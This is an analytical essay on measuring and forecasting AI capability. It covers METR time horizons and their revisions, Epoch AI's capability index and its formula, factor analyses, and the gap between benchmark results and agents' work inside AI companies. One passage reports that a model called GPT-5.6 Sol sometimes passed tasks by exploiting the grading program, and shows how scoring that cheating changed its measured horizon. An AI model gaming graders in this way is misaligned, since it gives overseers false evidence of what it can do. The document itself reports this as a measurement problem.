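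The estimated trend also depends on which lower bound is used for Mythos Preview. METR stops trusting its scale at 16 hours, but the interval for Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours, so the true horizon could well be below 16. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours some four months earlier. If Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, the horizon doubled at least once every 2.4 months, which would be a clear acceleration. If it was at least 8.5 hours, the doubling time could have been as long as 5.2 months, which is consistent with the older trend of one doubling every four months. A fit through all the models depends less on any single estimate than a comparison of two does, but a forecaster should still run it with both bounds, because an acceleration that appears only with the higher bound is weak evidence.

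### Revisions and scoring choices

METR's published horizons can change even when the models do not. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks, which it calls Time Horizon 1.1. METR (2026) reports that the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. These revisions added 1.9 doublings to the apparent progress between the GPT-4 version with the larger drop and GPT-5. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days.

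METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so follow a slightly different trend. It also points out that the new doubling time is within the old confidence interval. This is only limited reassurance, because the interval describes what would happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two sets overlap substantially. The difference between doubling times of 109 and 89 days shows that the choice of tasks alone can change the trend by about a fifth.

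A correction to METR's modelling in March 2026 had a smaller effect, cutting recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.6 went from 14.5 hours to about 12. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or a little over a month of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Because the correction affected recent models most, it also slightly slowed the estimated trend. Taking a third of a doubling off two years of growth would lengthen a doubling time of 89 days to about 93.

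Both revisions are small compared with the effect of scoring rules on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026 METR's estimate for this model was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. A model cheats when it passes a task without doing the work, for example by exploiting the program that grades it. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or at least 4.6 doublings. By comparison, the 95% interval spans 2.7 doublings for Mythos Preview and 3.7 for Opus 4.6. Metavert reports that METR considered none of the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust.

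The horizon is lowest when cheating attempts count as failures and highest when they count as successes. The low figure suits a forecaster who wants to know how much usable work the model delivers, because a faked result isn't usable. It probably understates what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts makes the horizon too long if models cheat mostly on tasks they can't solve, because it removes failures.

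A forecaster estimating a trend should apply the same rule for cheating to every model. If older models rarely cheated, the rule barely changes their horizons, and almost all of the 4.6 doublings would appear as a change in recent progress. At one doubling every four months, 4.6 doublings is about 18 months of growth.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR's update of 20 November 2026 addressed the shortage of hard tasks. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in their title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some people outside METR had asked for longer tasks months earlier. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that METR would need tasks of 16 hours to five days.

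According to Newsroom America, the human times for the new long tasks are estimates. METR needs these tasks to set an upper limit, because very capable models can fail them, but they also make the scale depend more on judgements about how long people would take. An appendix on difficulty estimation and human baselines addresses this problem, another covers diagnostics for the time horizon, and a section of the main text covers robustness checks. In October, Fithian had recommended reading horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially as test suites grow to include longer tasks.

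A forecaster can check how much the horizons depend on estimated human times by halving all the estimates, leaving the measured times alone, and refitting the curves. Older models' horizons will barely change, since they depend on short tasks that humans have done. If the newest models' horizons fall by half, they depend almost entirely on the estimates, and so does any acceleration that appears only in those models.

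Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models lagged on the new tasks that test judgement. They failed to design useful AI evaluations and were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, is hard to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to show. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but said much more work was needed.

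Two examples of judgement are not enough to estimate a trend, and the label "not useful" doesn't show how close the evaluations came to being useful. A forecaster should keep these results separate from the time horizon instead of averaging the two.

METR's horizons may also be too low for some purposes. One criticism in the same forum post is that METR does not test models in Claude Code or Codex, the programming products of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the post, these harnesses account for much of the improvement that programmers saw during 2025. If so, METR's horizon understates both what users of these products can do and how fast that improved.

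### Objections to the tasks and the human times

Witkin takes many of his objections to METR's tasks from METR's own paper, which lists five ways the tasks differ from real work. They can be scored automatically, they involve no other agents, they rarely limit resources, they seldom penalize a single mistake, and their environment changes only when the model acts on it. METR also scored the tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness". No model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues that this should have been the main result.

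The 30% figure is useful evidence that the headline horizon was too long for messy work, but it dates from March 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour, so it doesn't show how well the models of 2026 handle such tasks. In its reply, METR largely agrees with the general complaint. The paper described the differences openly, and the November update added open-ended tasks.

Witkin's objections to the human times are more fundamental, because METR uses these times as the scale for all its measurements. For the 97 HCAST tasks among the original 170, METR recruited most of the testers through its employees' professional network and used 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. Witkin considers it unscientific to generalise from so few people.

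The small number of testers per task matters less than Witkin suggests. Suppose that people's times on the same task typically vary by a factor of two. The average of three people's times is then off by 0.58 doublings, or about 50%. If the errors were independent, they would mostly cancel out over 97 tasks and leave the whole scale off by only about 4%, but they are not fully independent because many testers did several tasks. Near the limit of the test, where perhaps five tasks determine the horizon, the error is about 20%. Recruiting from one network, by contrast, creates a bias that would remain however many of METR's acquaintances took part.

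Witkin also points out that METR paid testers by the hour, which rewards slow work and would make horizons too long. But METR also paid a bonus for speed. On a task that takes 4 hours on average, a tester on $75 an hour would earn $300 in wages, $150 more for succeeding, and another $300 for being the fastest. Taking an extra hour earns $75 but risks the $300 speed bonus. The incentive to be slow is weaker than it would be under hourly pay alone, though a tester with no hope of being fastest would still gain by working slowly.

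At least one bias goes the other way. METR used only the times of people who succeeded. If slower testers are more likely to give up, the recorded times are too short, and so are the models' horizons.

Of the objections, contamination is the most likely to affect the trend. METR acknowledges that about 34% of the HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of METR's 46 task groups and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 were public without solutions. If newer models remember more of these solutions than older ones did, the measured horizon grows faster than ability. METR could measure this bias by refitting the curves without the public tasks.

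### How much a 50% horizon reveals about reliability

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low bar. A model that fails half the time is unsuitable for any job where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, yet the public took Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon as the length of work that AI could now do. He also notes that models still have room to improve on the test if we demand 80% or 95% success.

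METR addresses the first point by publishing an 80% horizon alongside the 50% horizon. The two can differ greatly in both level and growth. On METR's original suite, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to figures in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Three months later, Opus 4.5 had more than doubled the 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. That would have been a big advance for somebody who checks every result and discards the failures, but barely noticeable to somebody who needs the model to succeed four times in five.

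The 80% horizon has a practical advantage near the limit of the test because it can still fall well within the range that METR's tasks cover. For Opus 4.6, it was about 1 hour 10 minutes. It is less dependable below 30 minutes, where Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for AI, so a slight change in reliability can change the horizon a lot.

Marcus is right that there are no good data at 95% or 99% reliability. Extending Opus 4.5's curve would give a 95% horizon of about 2 minutes, but this figure isn't trustworthy because it depends on the exact shape of the curve where success is almost certain, and on the quality of the tasks. If 5% of short tasks were broken, even a perfect model could not do better than 95%. Measuring high reliability requires many carefully checked short tasks, which is a separate project from finding longer ones.

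### Exponential growth or a plateau

METR bases its claim that horizons grow exponentially on a straight line fitted to their logarithms. Ge and colleagues argue that a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, fits just as well. They fitted one to METR's 15 leading models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. Its inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025. METR had said such a point would lie far in the future.

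The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The gap is less impressive than it looks, because METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, while Ge and colleagues fitted theirs to the horizons themselves and compared the errors on that scale. A 10% error on a 3-hour horizon is 18 minutes, or 324 when squared, while a 100% error on GPT-4's 4-minute horizon is only 16 when squared. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, and the sigmoid has an extra parameter that helps it fit them. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the errors are not directly comparable, and say that they want to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a forecast of their own.

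Even so, we can test their sigmoid against later models. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here was June 2025. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, released shortly before and after that date, had horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes, so the ceiling would be between about 3 and 3.7 hours. Opus 4.5's horizon on the same suite was higher, at 4 hours 49 minutes, though the lower end of its confidence interval was 1 hour 49 minutes.

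Later horizons come from the revised suite, so the ceiling needs adjusting. If we raise it by 55%, as much as GPT-5's horizon rose in the revision, it becomes 4.8 to 5.7 hours. Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours is far above that, but the low end of its interval, 5 hours, falls within that range. For Mythos Preview, even the low end, 8.5 hours, is well above the ceiling, so the single sigmoid has failed.

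Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which a horizon is the product of two technologies, the base model and reasoning (the trained ability to work through a problem step by step before answering). Each follows its own S-curve. While one levels off, the other can keep the horizon growing, so a series of S-curves can look exponential until the breakthroughs stop. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning.

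Results from before June 2026 can't refute the claim that growth slows after that date, but the model does limit later growth. In June 2026 reasoning would be at half its ceiling, so it could at most double, and base models would be past half of theirs, so they would less than double. The horizon could therefore never reach four times its June 2026 value, a limit it would pass in February 2027 if it kept doubling every four months. METR's finding in November that some capabilities were still growing exponentially counts against a slowdown. But a fourfold rise from 16 hours is 64 hours, and METR will need reliable human times for tasks of that length to tell whether the horizon has risen that far.

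## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Many benchmarks become too easy for the best models within a year or two, so a longer record of progress has to combine benchmarks of different difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues, combines them with a formula from educational testing, where examiners need comparable marks for pupils who sat different exams. Epoch AI builds the ECI on the same formula.

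### How the formula works

Each model gets one number, its capability. Each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope controls how fast scores rise around that point. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains the trade-off behind the slope. If all the questions are about equally hard, a test separates models sharply but only within a narrow range. If their difficulty varies, the test covers a wide range but is noisier because it has few questions at each level.

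METR's curve for time horizons has the same shape. But METR measures a task's difficulty by how long humans take to do it, while Ho and colleagues infer a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, so they need no human testers.

Many different scales fit the scores equally well. We could add 5 to every capability and difficulty, or double them all and halve the slopes, and the formula would predict the same scores. Ho and colleagues therefore set the scale by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They then fitted the remaining values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the scores there would be if every model had been tested on every benchmark.

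This invented example uses the formula to compare two models, X and Y, that never took the same test. X took only an old test, and Y took only a new one. Models P and Q took both. The old test is the reference, with difficulty 0 and slope 1.

| Model | Old test | New test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | 5% | 1.0 |
| Q | 88% | 27% | 2.0 |
| X | 62% | not taken | 0.5 |
| Y | not taken | 73% | 3.0 |

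1. Take the natural logarithm of each model's odds on the old test. For P this is ln(73/27), or 1.0, and for Q it is 2.0. Because the old test is the reference, these are the two capabilities.
2. Do the same on the new test, which gives −2.9 for P and −1.0 for Q. One unit of capability raises the result by about 2, so the new test has a slope of 2. Q would need another half unit to reach 50%, so the difficulty is 2.5.
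3. Place the other two models. X has ln(62/38) on the old test, or 0.5. Y has 1.0 on the new test, which puts it half a unit above the difficulty, at 3.0.

Although X's raw score of 62% on the old test is close to Y's 73% on the new one, the formula predicts that X would score only about 2% on the new test and Y would score 95% on the old one.

The comparison depends entirely on P and Q. If Q had scored 37% on the new test instead of 27%, Y's estimated capability would fall from 3.0 to 2.6, even though Y's score would be unchanged. A real index has many such linking models, which makes it steadier, but the linking evidence is weakest for the newest and hardest tests. Ho and colleagues suspect they overestimated the difficulty of these tests because few models do well on them.

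### Errors that a common scale removes and keeps

A common scale largely solves the problem of individual tests saturating. The curve relating a model's ability to its score flattens near 100%, so a score of 98% on an easy test hardly affects the estimate, and harder tests determine the model's place on the scale. A common scale also handles missing scores better than a plain average, which would favour models that skip the hard tests.

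Combining benchmarks on one scale doesn't help when most of them saturate together. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model gets an ECI only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. If benchmark developers fall behind, the strongest models could have too few scores below 90% to get one.

Missing scores also bias the estimate when developers leave out the bad ones, because the formula then overestimates the model's capability from the good ones. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running its own tests and by collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether good or bad. Ho and colleagues used the highest result when a model had been tested in more than one setup, which has a similar effect. If testers try more setups on newer models, this makes progress look slightly faster than it was.

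Faulty items are another problem, because the formula assumes that a good enough model can reach 100%. Even a perfect model could score only 83.6% on SWE-bench Verified without inside knowledge. If that benchmark had a slope of 0.1 per ECI point, the formula would place such a model only 16 points above the benchmark's difficulty, however capable it was. Only benchmarks with fewer faults would raise the estimate.

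The most serious errors are the ones most benchmarks share, because the formula cannot separate capability from anything else that raises scores on all of them. For example, if companies trained their models more heavily every year on tasks that a computer can grade, and nearly all benchmarks consisted of such tasks, the scores would rise together. The formula would fit them well, but the index would grow faster than the models' usefulness in other work.

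Ho and colleagues tested for one version of this problem by comparing capabilities estimated from benchmarks that a major AI company had reported at least once with capabilities estimated from benchmarks that none had reported. The estimates from reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, or two to three months of progress at their estimated rate of 0.55 units a year. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of that size, so the difference may be due to chance. This result is mildly reassuring about cherry-picking and training aimed at particular tests, but not about training aimed at gradable tasks in general, which would raise the estimates from both groups.

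The growth rate also depends on which benchmarks are included. When Ho and colleagues refitted the formula on 100 random selections of their benchmarks, the rate ranged from 0.43 to 0.64 units a year (95% interval), so selection alone can move it by about a fifth either way. But their pool leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and so do random selections from it, so this range doesn't show how the rate would differ for a pool of, say, clerical and managerial tasks.

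### What a point on the ECI means

According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the ECI combines 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI sets its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models. Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval for every other model's position relative to these two.

One ECI point multiplies the odds corresponding to the expected score on a benchmark by e^α, where α is the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI gives the same difficulty, 145.4, for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. One point therefore raises the odds by 8% on WeirdML and by 23% on ARC-AGI.

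| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs to gain about 35 points on the common scale to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI. A rapid rise on one benchmark may therefore reflect how steeply its scores rise with capability rather than an unusually large improvement in the models.

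The zero of the scale is arbitrary, so it makes no sense to call a model with 150 "15% more capable" than one with 130. Differences are more meaningful. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this depends on the shape of the curve. With the logistic curve, going from 50% to 90% on a test counts as much as going from 90% to 98.8%. With a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the first gain counts 4.5 times as much as the second. Ho and colleagues tried both shapes, and both predicted scores about equally well. This gives some support to Lewis, who doubts that capability has a scale with equal intervals. Without such a scale, rates of change aren't meaningful. The problem is smaller in practice, because a well-filled index places most models by tests on which they score in the middle, where the two shapes differ little.

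Difficulty on this scale is also difficulty for AI. Epoch AI points out that the ECI compares language models with one another, so it doesn't reflect how hard the tasks are for people. To give the points a more tangible meaning, Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. The figures in Ho and colleagues' paper agree. Their conversion is

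horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

and a quarter of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 multiplies the horizon by 1.9 or 2.2, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet we use. This is an observed relationship between two indicators, though, and it could change.

A bend in the index may not reflect a real change in the rate of progress. Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting accelerations on simulated data. The method usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average when the rate hadn't changed. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study.

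ECI values from different sources or dates shouldn't be mixed either. Epoch AI refits all the values together whenever it adds data, so a model's ECI can change even if nobody has retested it. Anthropic has its own version with many internal benchmarks, and the scores from that version are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to a summary page titled *Epoch AI*.

### Whether one number is enough

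A single number can't show that a model is strong at programming but weak at reading images. Ho and colleagues found such patterns in their data. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, where models work out the location of a photograph. These patterns matter to a forecaster to the extent that ignoring them makes forecasts less accurate.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested this on a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, which evaluates all models in one harness. Zhu used a copy from 6 July 2026 with 421 model configurations (a model at a given reasoning setting) and twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were "economic", meaning they imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps and tools. The main tests use only the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks.

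Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis. Most concern factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities, called factors, that explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together.

| Hypothesis | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of the shared variance | 74.5%, met |
| It follows release date | R² of at least 0.30 | 0.505, met |
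| It shrinks once the date trend is removed | Share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points, not met |
| Economic benchmarks form a factor of their own | A separate factor survives date adjustment | Only one factor survives, not met |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one average | Interval for the reduction in error excludes zero, and most of the four benchmarks improve | 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055), met |

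By the structural test, the economic benchmarks do not measure a separate ability. In the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their average or three factors. The average explained 77.1% of the variance in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 80.8%. Using three factors improved predictions for the eight non-economic benchmarks by a similar amount on average, so the extra information isn't specific to economic work.

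The two tests give different results because their standards differ. One test counts a second factor as real only if it explains more variance than a factor in random data of the same size usually would. With only 96 configurations, a weak second ability could easily fail that test. The predictive test can detect a much smaller effect, but its result holds only for linear regression methods. It reverses for methods based on decision trees, though these predicted economic scores less well overall. Using three factors was also Zhu's own choice, since none of the usual rules selected more than one for the main analysis. Using two, four or five gave the same result.

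Zhu's result supports using one index for a rough picture of overall progress, because using three factors instead of the average cut the typical prediction error by only about 9%. The result gives less support to using the index for a particular kind of work. When Zhu hid one of the four economic benchmarks, the other three were still among the predictors, so we don't know how well academic tests alone would have predicted the hidden one.

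The correlations are also high partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. Even two unrelated skills would correlate if both improved every year. In Zhu's data, a model's release date and size alone explained 46% of the variance in economic scores. If companies shifted their training from mathematics to office work, scores in the two areas could stop rising together, and we could not have predicted this from past correlations.

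*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaced the single capability with four: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. It predicted held-out scores much better than a single index did. But the data included human test-takers, who tend to find the abstract puzzles easy and the science questions hard, while many models show the opposite pattern. Some of the improvement may come from fitting people and models together, which isn't necessary for tracking models alone.

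The four-axis index also shows that extra dimensions are harder to estimate reliably. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, and the fits produced different axes until its creators added assumptions, such as that new releases in a model family usually improve. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and some forecasts of when AI would overtake those groups shifted by months or years as a result.

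A simpler compromise is to keep the general index and look at one domain at a time. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes versions for mathematics and software engineering. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as we would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. But Epoch AI scales each domain's scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so we can't use them to tell whether AI has improved faster at mathematics than at programming.

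### Linking two versions of a test

When a test changes, it is safest to treat the old and new versions as separate benchmarks, each with its own difficulty and slope, and to link them through models scored on both. Joining the two series of scores directly assumes they share a scale.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked this assumption for METR's January 2026 revision. Costa fitted a line to the logarithms of the old and new horizons for seven systems. A slope of 1 would mean that the revision multiplied every horizon by the same factor, which is a level bias. The slope was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), which is a trend bias, because one doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one.

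Dividing the old doubling time of 109 days by 1.206 gives 90 days, close to the 89 that METR reported. Costa used METR's published horizons, so this agreement is not independent confirmation. A forecaster who has to convert old horizons should also try the ends of the interval, which give doubling times of 107 and 78 days. Costa's method also treats the old horizons as exact, even though they are noisy.

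Costa calculates that a link based on just seven systems can reliably detect that a slope differs from 1 only if the difference is at least about 25%, and that detecting a 10% difference would take around 31 systems. Many revisions could therefore distort a trend without anyone being able to show it.

The relationship between two benchmarks also depends on the units. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with different questions and answer options. The slope was 1.31 with plain percentages but 0.98 with the logarithm of the odds (log odds). The new test therefore seems to stretch the scale when scores are percentages, but this effect almost disappears with log odds.

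### How much the public record can support

Costa's larger aim was to forecast AI milestones from training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. This failed for lack of data. Of 62 selected systems, 43 had a compute estimate and 26 had a METR horizon, but only seven had both. Which figure was missing depended largely on whether a system was open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate but no horizon, while 19 of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate. Fitting a line through the seven systems with both assumes that they are typical of the other 55, which Costa gives good reasons to doubt.

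Costa also counted the sources of 71 quantitative results and found that 52 (73.2%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. We can measure this concentration by squaring each source's share, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the sum. METR's squared share is 0.536 of a total of 0.542, so the record is as concentrated as if it had 1.85 equally represented sources, although it includes 16.

These figures may not hold for the whole field. The audit is a single-author preprint, and Costa stresses that the sample is not a census. Costa chose the systems partly for an analysis of compute and capability, which probably raised METR's share. Ho and colleagues set out to collect many benchmarks and had far more varied data, so the audit is better evidence about forecasts that rely on compute and time horizons than about the ECI.

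### Checks before relying on an index

Users should refit the index without each benchmark in turn and see how much their conclusion changes. They should also drop whole groups, such as all programming tests, because removing one benchmark can have little effect while closely related ones remain. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. If the forecast is about speed, users should check whether the estimated rate of progress is stable, not just the rankings. Zhu cites a price index for AI services, built from benchmark scores, in which removing benchmarks flagged for contamination left the rankings almost identical (a correlation of 0.998) but changed the index by 0.49 log points a year, or a factor of about 1.6 every year.

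When a benchmark is revised, the user should re-estimate the whole series from one set of data instead of adding new values to an old chart. Otherwise a correction like the one to FrontierMath, which raised scores across the board, would look like progress. Keeping a dated copy of the old data lets the user separate the effect of the revision from that of new models.

The most informative way to check the index is against a test it doesn't use. Ho and colleagues did not include METR's tasks among their 38 benchmarks. They fitted the conversion from index scores to time horizons on about 60% of the models METR had measured, checked it on the rest, and reported an R² of 0.85. For the 18 single benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was 0.62. For GPT-5, the conversion gives about 3 hours, which is 0.4 doublings above METR's original measurement of 2 hours 17 minutes.

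METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks that a computer can grade, so they share some of the benchmarks' faults. For a forecast about office work, a better left-out test would be a set of real office tasks that people judge. It also helps to check whether the index can predict which models do better on the left-out test among those released within a few months of each other. If it can't, a high correlation over several years may only mean that the index and the test scores were both rising.

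## Allowing for the gap between tests and real work

A model that passes tests built from office tasks may still do badly in an office. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Forecasters could do little more than guess at the size of this gap until autumn 2026, when data on the AI agents working inside OpenAI and Google made a rough estimate possible.

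### Why tests overstate usefulness at work

Test designers remove much of what makes work hard. METR's tasks can be scored automatically and involve no other agents. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the creators of the HCAST tasks also tried to write unambiguous instructions that needed little context. Lee points out that tasks in real workplaces are often connected to other tasks and require dealing with other people. Goals may change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Todd's example in *the most important graph in ai right* is getting a shelf installed, and even that means choosing a design, hiring a contractor, agreeing on a price and checking the work.

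METR's messiness scores show how far its tasks were from real work. The HCAST and RE-Bench tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR found fairly consistent results across its messier and tidier tasks, but all of those tasks were in the lower half of the scale. Using that finding to predict how well a model writes research papers extends a trend beyond the data, as does estimating a time horizon longer than any task in the test.

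AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment that gave agents work from the upper half. Researchers gave the agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The reviewers, who had written the original papers, rejected both results. The agents had proposed directions that the reviewers found impressive, but dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. The agents also gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. An agent has little opportunity to fail in these ways when the goal is fixed and a computer scores the result.

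Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time would fail on both papers 9% of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

### Why field data can understate ability

Field data describe the models people were using at the time of collection. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), OpenAI published its latest figures on 18 November, the day it released GPT-6.2 Astra. The figures go up to October, but some are averages for August to October, so their midpoint is mid-September, about two months before the release. If horizons double every four months, a two-month lag makes the estimated horizon about 30% too short.

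Test results can also lag. METR says that it may not measure a model for some time after its release, and that it skips some models entirely. Unreleased models add to the lag. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that including recent internal models raised an estimate of the speedup in Anthropic's progress from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

Slow adoption also hides ability. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record for autonomous work will not by itself persuade companies to hand work over. Measures of use or output therefore understate ability while people are still learning to rely on the models, and overstate its growth as they catch up. At OpenAI, agents' working time per researcher grew from half an eight-hour day in May to 5.7 such days in October. Much of that growth, 3.5 doublings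 in five months, probably reflects new habits rather than ability. Adoption was still uneven in October, when the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day and the top tenth used at least $23,000.

Success rates count only the tasks that people give to agents, so slow adoption affects them less. This makes them a better basis for estimating the gap.

### Naam's comparison

Naam mainly compared horizons converted from the ECI with internal horizons for the same models. He also made comparisons with the best models available on 1 September and with *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very fast progress.

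| Projected 80% horizon | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's |
|---|---|---|
| From benchmarks, for the same models | 33 | 41 |
| From benchmarks, for the best models on 1 September | 133 | 177 |
| From *AI 2027* | 111 | 114 |

The benchmark horizon for 1 September was 26.7 hours. Dividing that by 133 and 177 gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If Naam used the same internal horizons throughout, the benchmark horizons for the matched models were a little over 6 hours.

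The ratios of 33 and 41 are better estimates of the gap between tests and work than the ratio of 133, which is four times as large as 33 because it compares the work of one set of models with the test results of a better set. That factor of four is two doublings, or eight months of progress at one doubling every four months.

A constant ratio of 33 is about five doublings. If each doubling takes four months, agents inside OpenAI would reach any given horizon about 20 months later than benchmarks suggest. For Google, the delay would be 21 months.

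We can check Naam's figure of 12 minutes against OpenAI's published success rates. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. We can place the two groups at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and draw a curve of the kind METR uses through them. The curve gives a success rate of 50% for tasks of 2 hours 13 minutes and 80% for tasks of 16 minutes. The 16-minute estimate is close to Naam's, but it relies on extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either group.

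The benchmark side of the ratio is less certain. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes on METR's tasks. With a doubling every four months, the best models would have reached about 4 hours by September. To reach Naam's 26.7 hours, the horizon would have had to double every month and a half. The conversion from the ECI may overestimate the strongest models' horizons, which is a more likely explanation for much of the difference than faster progress. METR can't confirm a horizon that long with its own tasks.

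Any such error affects both companies' ratios. The similarity of 33 and 41 therefore adds little confidence that either is right.

We can avoid the conversion by comparing OpenAI's 12 minutes with METR's measurement of Opus 4.6, which gives a ratio of about 6. This is probably a floor, since OpenAI's staff should have had models better than Opus 4.6 in the autumn. If their models were as good as METR's trend implies for September, the ratio was about 20. A range of 6 to 33, or 2.5 to 5 doublings, is more defensible than Naam's single figure.

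### How the companies measure success

METR and OpenAI both report success rates by task length but measure them differently. The table uses the method OpenAI described in September.

| | METR's tests | OpenAI's internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A fixed set | Whatever researchers give to agents |
| Human time | Measured for some tasks, estimated for others | Estimated |
| Judge of success | Mostly an automatic score | An AI agent that looks for evidence of the outcome |
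| Unclear outcomes | Rare by design | Left out |
| Human help | None | Possible |

Several of these differences make OpenAI's success rates look too good. Leaving out unclear outcomes probably removes many open-ended tasks, which agents find hard. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and in September, high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what agents produced. Seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and an AI judge could miss some of these mistakes.

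Human help could matter even more. OpenAI's September report counted tasks as successful even if a person had stepped in, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. The November report describes its rates as the share of tasks that agents completed on their own. We shouldn't join the two series, because a change in how OpenAI counts tasks done with help would look like a change in ability. If the 35% for longer tasks did include aided successes at the September rate, agents would have completed less than 18% of those tasks alone.

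The estimates of human time may have the opposite effect. If OpenAI's estimates leave out the time a person needs to get to know the code and METR's include it, OpenAI would list a shorter time for the same task, making the gap look wider than it is.

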